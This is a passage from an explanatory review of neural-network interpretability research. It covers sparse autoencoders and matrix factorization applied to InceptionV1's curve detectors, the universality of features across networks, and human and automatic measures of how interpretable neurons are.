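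The factors for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues strengthened the core neurons in GPT-2 Large, the scores of all seven days rose by between 4.7 and 6.0. Strengthening the neurons that belonged only to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered those of most other days. The same neurons can appear in several factors, as letters do in words, but these smaller sets of neurons also have meanings of their own.

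Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 factors at a time, far fewer than the features in a large sparse autoencoder. A language model did most of the scoring, and its ratings agreed well with people's ratings on a sample of 50. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that semi-NMF can compete with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

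## What did sparse autoencoders find in the same network?

A sparse autoencoder usually learns more units than the layer has neurons, unlike non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a photograph with fewer. The extra units are needed because a layer in superposition may hold more features than neurons. Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in June 2024 and found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron detected.

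### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$x\approx \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. Each feature's detector has the same form as a neuron in the next layer: a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to minimise

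$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures how accurately the directions reproduce the neurons' activations. With more directions than neurons, many different sets could reproduce them exactly, so the second term penalises the directions' total activation to narrow the choice. This penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

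In the invented layer where dog A produces (1, 0), dog B (0, 1) and a car (1, 1), two directions, one along each neuron, can describe all three inputs. But a car then needs both directions at strength 1, for a total of 2. A third direction along (1, 1) describes the car equally well with a total of 1.41. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder more likely to learn a car feature, even though no neuron detects only cars.

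*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied this to the five early layers that the Distill team had catalogued:

| Layer | Neurons used | Features per neuron | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a (3 × 3 branch) | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b (5 × 5 branch) | 96 | 8 | 768 |

Gorton took activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet image and trained sparse autoencoders on 5 billion vectors in total, counting repeats. Most positions, such as those in the background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This saved computation, but as a result the features best describe the more active parts of images.

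Gorton also checked that the network was the one the Distill team had studied. A widely used PyTorch version handled one normalisation step slightly differently, which significantly changed the network's behaviour, and Gorton corrected that step.

In the last two layers, Gorton trained on a single branch, assuming that a feature would mostly stay in the branch whose patch size suited it best. But according to Bozoukov, Gorton later noted that many features spread across branches and that training on the whole layer would be better.

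### Curves in the gaps

Gorton tested the learned features of mixed3b on drawn curves like those the Distill team had used. Some features closely matched the ten known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps the ten leave, responding at angles where no single-curve neuron did.

These new detectors use only the activations of existing neurons. They could, for example, use double curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curves at two very different angles. Suppose a double curve neuron $D$ outputs 1 for both a curve in a gap and a curve at a second angle, while an ordinary curve detector $C$ outputs 1 only for the second. Then $\max(0,D-C)$ is 1 for the curve in the gap and 0 for the other. A neuron in the next layer could do the same subtraction, so the information was already available to the rest of the network, although a list of single neurons would not show it.

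The features that match known neurons support the Distill labels. The training objective doesn't favour single neurons, because rotating all the activation vectors would rotate the best set of directions with them. So when a learned feature responds like one of the ten neurons, the neuron's tuning is unlikely to be an accident of the basis. This doesn't show that the feature's direction points along that neuron, because a mixture of several neurons could respond in much the same way. Gorton doesn't report how many features have a matching neuron.

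### Splitting neurons

The Distill catalogue had left neuron 44 of conv2d1 without a category. Gorton found that this neuron, though hard to interpret alone, contributes to several interpretable features, including detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and edges. One of these, feature 196, responds fairly cleanly to a gradual change in brightness.

Neuron 376 of mixed3b was already labelled as a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle. The original label was not wrong, but it combined two things that the layer can distinguish.

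The most detailed example is neuron 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector that the Distill team had already suspected of being polysemantic. It contributes mainly to three features: one for each of the two curves, and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the two single-curve features.

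The two single-curve features are good evidence that the rest of the branch distinguishes the two curves. If every neuron in the branch, including neuron 359, gave the same output for both, no autoencoder could separate them. The effect of the penalty is more ambiguous. The double feature may have been an error that the higher penalty removed, but a higher penalty also favours more specialised features in general.

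Gorton describes the work as a "very early report" and thinks that the examples represent a wider trend, but does not try to establish this systematically. The main examples are one feature from each layer and a selection of the new curve detectors. They show that such features exist, but not how common they are or whether a random feature is easier to understand than a random neuron. Gorton did not switch the features off to see whether later layers depend on them.

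### Later layers

The Distill team found the early layers of InceptionV1 easier to understand than the later ones, so an improvement over neurons would matter more in the later layers. Bozoukov reports that Gorton also found interpretable features in mixed5b, where neurons are hardest to interpret, and a circuit connecting them to mixed5a. Gorton called this work a preliminary exploration.

Bozoukov used a sparse autoencoder without a sparsity penalty on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. It keeps the 32 largest feature activations for each vector and sets the others to zero. He chose it partly because ordinary sparse autoencoders can waste much of their capacity on features that almost never fire. In one autoencoder trained on a language model, only 12 million of the 34 million features were in use.

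Sparse autoencoders trained on whole layers, with 16 features per neuron, found many features for animals. In mixed4b, these features often depend on the direction an animal faces or its place in the picture, while in mixed4d and mixed4e many are specific to one kind of animal. In one circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and right both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which leads to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs. The first step resembles the Distill team's dog-head circuit, in which two mirrored pathways merge.

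The evidence for this circuit is fairly weak. Bozoukov traced connections by removing a whole activation vector related to a feature and finding which vector in the next layer changed most. Removing a whole vector also removes every other feature at that position, so the change could have come from one of those.

The strength of his evidence on branches also depends on how he calculated the "total norm". The animal-face feature has about 40% of its total norm in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4c, which contains 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. A random direction would have about 12.5% there if the figure is a share of squared weights, but about 35% if it is a ratio of lengths, so the 40% is far above chance only in the first case.

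### Does the penalty invent features?

The calculation that favoured a separate car feature also favours a combined feature when the network has no such feature. Suppose a layer represents fur along (1, 0) and floppy ears along (0, 1), and later layers always read the two separately. For an image with both, the sparsity penalty is again 2 with two features and 1.41 with a dedicated "furry floppy ear" feature. If fur and floppy ears often appear together, the autoencoder may learn the combination. Gorton's fur-specific boundary detector could be a feature of the network or a combination of this kind, and we can't tell which just from its having a clear meaning.

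The number of features is also partly the researcher's choice. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied features that vary continuously, like the angle of a curve. They trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to dozens, each covering a smaller arc.

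The geometry explains most of this. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions is a sum of both, with a total activation of $1/\cos(\varphi/2)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. This total is 1.41 with four directions around the circle, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The circle is the same in each case, so the number of features does not show how many parts it has.

In a large autoencoder, this could leave fewer features for rare things. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many learned features $n_i$ to spend on each real feature $i$, which appears with probability $p_i$:

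$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\;\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i n_i=N$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$, and $N$ is the size of the autoencoder. If dividing a common continuous feature keeps reducing the loss slightly, it is better to keep dividing it than to learn a rare feature. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered only 3 million real ones because it used most of the others to represent a single continuous feature.

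The same researchers found a strong reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points varied in strength as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving after about two learned features per dimension, probably because a detector with a fixed threshold can no longer pick out a narrow arc. If a feature fires when its input exceeds 0.9, points of strength 1 activate it within 26 degrees of its direction and points of strength 2 within 63 degrees, while points of strength 0.5 never activate it. Curves in photographs can be faint or strong, so they more closely resemble the points that vary in strength.

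The test on InceptionV1 was inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on the 480 neurons of mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another one. The autoencoder may have finely divided continuous features, or it may simply have learned duplicates. The penalty does little to discourage duplicates, since it is the same for one feature at strength 2 as for two identical copies at strength 1. Either way, the number of features the autoencoder found is not a count of the things the layer represents.

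### One feature cut into slices

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two good ways for an autoencoder to represent a continuous feature. A few learned features can together span the whole space in which the continuous feature varies, and all of them are active whenever it appears. For a circle, these would be its two axes. Alternatively, each learned feature can cover one part of the continuous feature's range, as the curve features seem to do.

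In practice, sparse autoencoders mostly found an untidy mixture of features. On artificial data built from known shapes, an autoencoder with 512 features recovered the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, it used the same features for unrelated shapes, and with many more, it used redundant features for each shape. A researcher studying a real network has to choose this number without knowing the right answer.

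Bhalla and colleagues object to reading a sparse autoencoder's features one at a time, but they don't conclude that the autoencoder loses the information. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry, and on the artificial data the researchers recovered the original shapes by grouping features that tended to fire together or to exclude one another. Splitting a shape across features could also explain why autoencoders trained from different random starts often learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle.

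Fel and colleagues extend their argument for one continuous curve feature to Gorton's detectors, and call the large number of them "an artifact of the featurizer". The sparsity penalty in an ordinary sparse autoencoder counts every active direction separately, so it is larger when several directions represent a multidimensional feature exactly than when one direction approximates each stretch of it. The penalty in their own method counts a whole block of directions once, so it does not favor that approximation.

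This is a good argument about the autoencoder's features, but it cannot fully explain the neurons. InceptionV1 learned its ten curve detectors during ordinary training, without a sparsity penalty of this kind. Each detector responds to a limited range of angles, and later neurons give different weights to different detectors. So at least some of the slicing by angle is in the network itself. There is less reason to attribute the new detectors in the gaps to the network, because they exist as separate units only in the autoencoder.

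In 2024, Gorton had already noted evidence that the curve features form a continuous arrangement. The group crosscoder, Gorton's method for comparing rotated and mirrored images, partly takes this into account. It reads the activations for the original image only, but predicts those for all 32 versions. Each feature's direction therefore consists of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers, which record how the layer's response changes as the image turns. The method still learns separate features for curves at different angles.

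### Newer vision networks

Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on many other image networks. For example, the online post *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders* released eight autoencoders for different layers of a vision transformer, each with 65,536 features, and described its findings as preliminary.

Fel and colleagues compare single directions with blocks of directions more directly in DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained without labels. They calculated how many bits it takes to describe the network's activations to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits specify which units are active. Choosing 4 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 110, even though 4 blocks of three directions also contain 12 directions. Blocks of two to four directions generally gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks that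 could hold up to 16 directions used only about three on average.

A shorter description is a reason to prefer blocks, but it doesn't show that later layers treat each block as one thing. The researchers also found that the best block for an ImageNet category detected it better than the best single direction did. This comparison is biased towards blocks, because the researchers could choose the most useful direction inside each block for every category.

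The clearest result concerns lighting, where the right answer was known. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. They searched for blocks that followed the lighting and found one that tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another that tracked its shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve models. The researchers do not propose blocks as a universal unit either, and suspect that the method would work poorly on language and video.

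## Do the findings hold beyond InceptionV1?

Olah and his co-authors used InceptionV1 for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary networks. They also developed their methods around it. When Zimmermann and colleagues made optimised images for several other networks in 2023, the usual settings did not transfer well, and the best settings sometimes differed even between neurons in the same layer.

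The Distill group looked for the same detectors in other networks. Other researchers later asked whether the neurons in other networks are as easy to understand as InceptionV1's, regardless of what they detect, and eventually compared hundreds of networks.

### Curve detectors in other networks

*Zoom In* calls its third claim universality: similar features and circuits form "across models and tasks". Researchers already accepted that image networks learn Gabor filters in their first layer. *Zoom In* argues that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those to recur too.

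"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports that a few low-level features formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The paper calls this evidence "anecdotal" because not enough work had gone into comparing networks, and it leaves open whether other features recur across networks as these low-level ones do.

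*High-Low Frequency Detectors* goes further for one family, finding the detectors at similar depths in four networks. Measured as the layer's index divided by the number of layers, the depth is about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. Each network has its own family covering the full circle of orientations, and the examples are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. The agreement in depth is a little less impressive than it looks, because AlexNet has so few layers that neighbouring ones are more than ten percentage points apart.

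The weights are better evidence. The team factorized the weights into these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, they found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse texture, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. So the networks share both the detector and a way of building it. Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they did not report how many networks they searched or which families they failed to find. They list only three candidates in an AlexNet trained on places.

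Universality affects how useful the catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons is. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new network. Olah and colleagues write that if it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

### When two neurons match

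A common way to compare two networks is to run the same images through both and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues point out that such neurons may still detect different things. For example, one may detect fur texture while the other is a sophisticated detector for dog bodies.

Suppose 100 patches out of 10,000 show dogs and another 10 show fur on something else. The dog detector fires on the 100, and the fur detector fires on all 110. If both neurons output only 0 or 1, their correlation is 0.95, even though only the fur detector would fire for a fur coat. A larger random sample would not help, because it would contain about the same proportion of fur without dogs. A researcher would have to choose images that separate fur from dogs, as the drawn angles separated curves from tangents.

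In *Convergent Learning* (2015), one of the first systematic comparisons, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained networks of AlexNet's design from different random starting weights and matched their neurons by correlation. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of neurons could also span the same space in two networks even though the individual neurons differed. For example, one network might have neurons for $A$ and $B$, while the other has neurons for $A+B$ and $A-B$. Both layers then carry the same information, but labels for the neurons in the first would not fit those in the second.

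The later soft-matching comparison of small image classifiers suggests that the neuron axes are not arbitrary, but this doesn't mean that every neuron has a counterpart in the other networks.

Olah and colleagues describe a stricter test. Researchers would characterise several features closely and show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. They would then check whether the same weights connect them. The work on high-low frequency detectors comes closest, but it covers only one family of features in one early layer, and no comparable work exists for the dog-head circuit.

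### A prediction about brains

Neuroscientists had reported curve detectors in animals long before the Distill articles, so finding them in an artificial network did not predict anything new about brains. Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature in an artificial network first, and then in a brain, would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

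*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023) found something similar. Zhiwei Ding and colleagues recorded from neurons in mice and trained a network to predict their responses. They used this model to create several different images that should all excite the same neuron, much as the diversity term does in feature visualization, and then showed the images to the mice to confirm that they excited the neuron.

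For some neurons, the part of the image that affected their response had two halves. One half had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain a texture in any position. In natural images that excited these neurons, the border between the halves tended to fall on an object boundary where the spatial frequency changed.

This only partly supports the prediction. Both kinds of neuron respond where one texture meets another, and both could help find the edges of objects. But the mouse neurons require a particular pattern on one side, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to many fine textures on one side and many smooth ones on the other. An early visual area that helps separate objects from their background might also develop such neurons for reasons that have little to do with how artificial networks learn.

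### Neurons for people and ideas

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, Distill, March 2021) describes striking neurons in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume.

These images look almost nothing alike, so a test based on appearance would count the neuron as polysemantic. But its cases help to predict one another, unlike those of 4e:55. Someone who knew that the neuron responded to the photographs and the written word might well guess that it would also respond to Spider-Man.

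Goh and his co-authors also showed that written words could cause CLIP to misclassify objects. When they attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, the network classified the apple as an iPod.

*Complete or Sparse* compares single-concept neurons in artificial networks with the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" that researchers reported in the human medial temporal lobe. The comparison is suggestive, but such reports start from neurons that somebody noticed, so they show that highly specific neurons exist in very different systems but not what share of neurons are that specific.

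### Are newer networks easier to understand?

Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to expect progress after InceptionV1. Larger networks have more neurons and so less need to store several features in one neuron, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like a person's. They tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million captioned images.

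The researchers reused Borowski and colleagues' test, in which people pick which of two photographs activates a neuron more strongly. In each network, they chose 84 neurons at random, drawing first a layer and then a neuron within it, and 30 people judged each neuron. After removing careless participants, they had 76,000 answers. They designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice.

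People chose correctly about 80% of the time in all nine networks when they had photographs as references. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it did not correlate with how well people understood the neurons.

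GoogLeNet's neurons were not dramatically clearer than those of its successors, which is encouraging for extending the circuits work to those models. But this was still the easy version of the test, because the images that strongly excited a neuron, both references and test photographs, came from roughly its top 200 of 1.2 million.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs. People did much worse with photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, even though only about 12,000 images excite the neuron more. When the references were optimised images, their performance was close to chance. Even if people understood a neuron well in the easy test, they did not necessarily understand it in the harder one.

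### A score for 835 networks

Human tests are too expensive for more than a small sample of neurons. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images that excite the neuron most and least, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test photographs. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set, the program computes

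$$D=\bigl[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\bigr]-\bigl[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\bigr]$$

and converts it into a probability of choosing correctly, which is 0.5 when $D=0$ and approaches 1 as $D$ grows. Suppose the exciting photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to the exciting references and 0.4 to the others, while the second photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then $D=0.3-(-0.1)=0.4$, and the program favours the right answer.

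Across the neurons people had already judged, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human performance. Noise in the human data limited the possible correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the neurons the program rated easy and worst on those it rated hard.

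They later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and GoogLeNet ranked first. This supports the impression that led the Distill group to choose it. It also makes the selection problem more serious, because the main evidence for studying single neurons comes from the network where this kind of test works best.

GoogLeNet's lead is modest, because the networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The clearest neurons scored about 0.95 in most networks, which differed mainly in their least clear neurons. Some networks had a cluster of neurons that scored barely above chance. GoogLeNet may therefore lead because it has fewer incomprehensible neurons, not because its best neurons are clearer.

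More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Similarly, a ResNet-50's average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with detectors that are harder to recognise. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports more mixed results using different measures. Vision transformers were usually less interpretable, but so were smaller and less accurate convolutional networks.

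Wider layers scored higher, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found when they widened a layer of AlexNet. More surprisingly, scores fell over the first fifth of a typical network, then rose steadily until the last tenth. The Distill group had found InceptionV1's later neurons harder to understand, but the two results measure different things, because the score uses only images that produce extreme activations and so misses a neuron's weaker, secondary responses.

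### Clear features or well-placed ones?

A network could score badly because its features are obscure, or because clear features are spread over several neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, separated these explanations by testing both neurons and learned directions in the same networks. They found the directions with CRAFT, which applies non-negative matrix factorization to many images at once. In three experiments, 481 people gave 16,835 answers about the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16.

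People recognised a common pattern more reliably for the learned directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The researchers also calculated how closely each direction $d$ lined up with a single neuron. For a layer of $p$ neurons, the measure is

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt p-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt p-1}$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' sizes and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of the direction. In a layer of four neurons, a direction that uses one neuron scores 1, one that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0.

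Tests on directions showed that ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16. Tests on neurons did not show this, because ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons. GoogLeNet's high rank might likewise mean that its features happen to line up well with its neurons, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of test on GoogLeNet.

The evidence that learned directions are clearer than single neurons is mixed. The 2025 paper *From superposition to sparse codes* cites earlier work in which combinations of neurons were clearer on average. But when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared one network layer with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, they found no systematic difference in their automatic score. They call this analysis exploratory, and it used a different method of finding directions from the earlier work and no human judges.

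### A flaw in the test

Participants can also pass the standard test without understanding the neuron. For example, if all the weakly activating references show corn, they can reject the test photograph that shows corn and choose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing the strongly exciting references with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Without this shortcut, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

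In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and this transformer 80%. Measured from these new baselines, the transformer is ahead, with a gain of about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. Small differences between networks in the earlier studies are therefore unreliable.

The automatic score allows the same shortcut. Suppose both test photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to the exciting references, so those references do not help distinguish them. If the similarities to the weakly activating references are 0.3 for the right photograph and 0.7 for the wrong one, then $D=0.1-(-0.3)=0.4$, as in the first example. GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks with a measured baseline, so it is unclear whether it would still rank first after a correction.

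Instead of choosing between photographs, people in the 2026 study either clicked where they thought a feature would fire in a new image or described the feature in their own words. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, a standard vision transformer trained with labels scored 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80. Features that fired in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, which may help explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than its predecessor DINOv2. Confidence was highest for descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 came last in the clicking task.

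These results come only from the final layers of six networks, and they concern sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Colin and colleagues tested features because they regard neurons in vision models as too often polysemantic for a fair comparison.

### Language models

Neurons proved harder to label in language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with learned features. According to a summary by Colin and colleagues, one of the study's authors rated 162 units, using examples from across each unit's range, and found the learned features substantially more interpretable. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but many researchers came to believe that language models spread their features over several neurons. Superposition is a plausible reason. It favours rare features, and text mentions a vast number of people, places and topics, most of them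 rarely.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should get as far as they can with individual neurons before turning to learned features, which reproduce a model's activations only approximately. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used attribution to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful. They sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in another model. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. But the 23 neurons were hand-picked, and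 Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.
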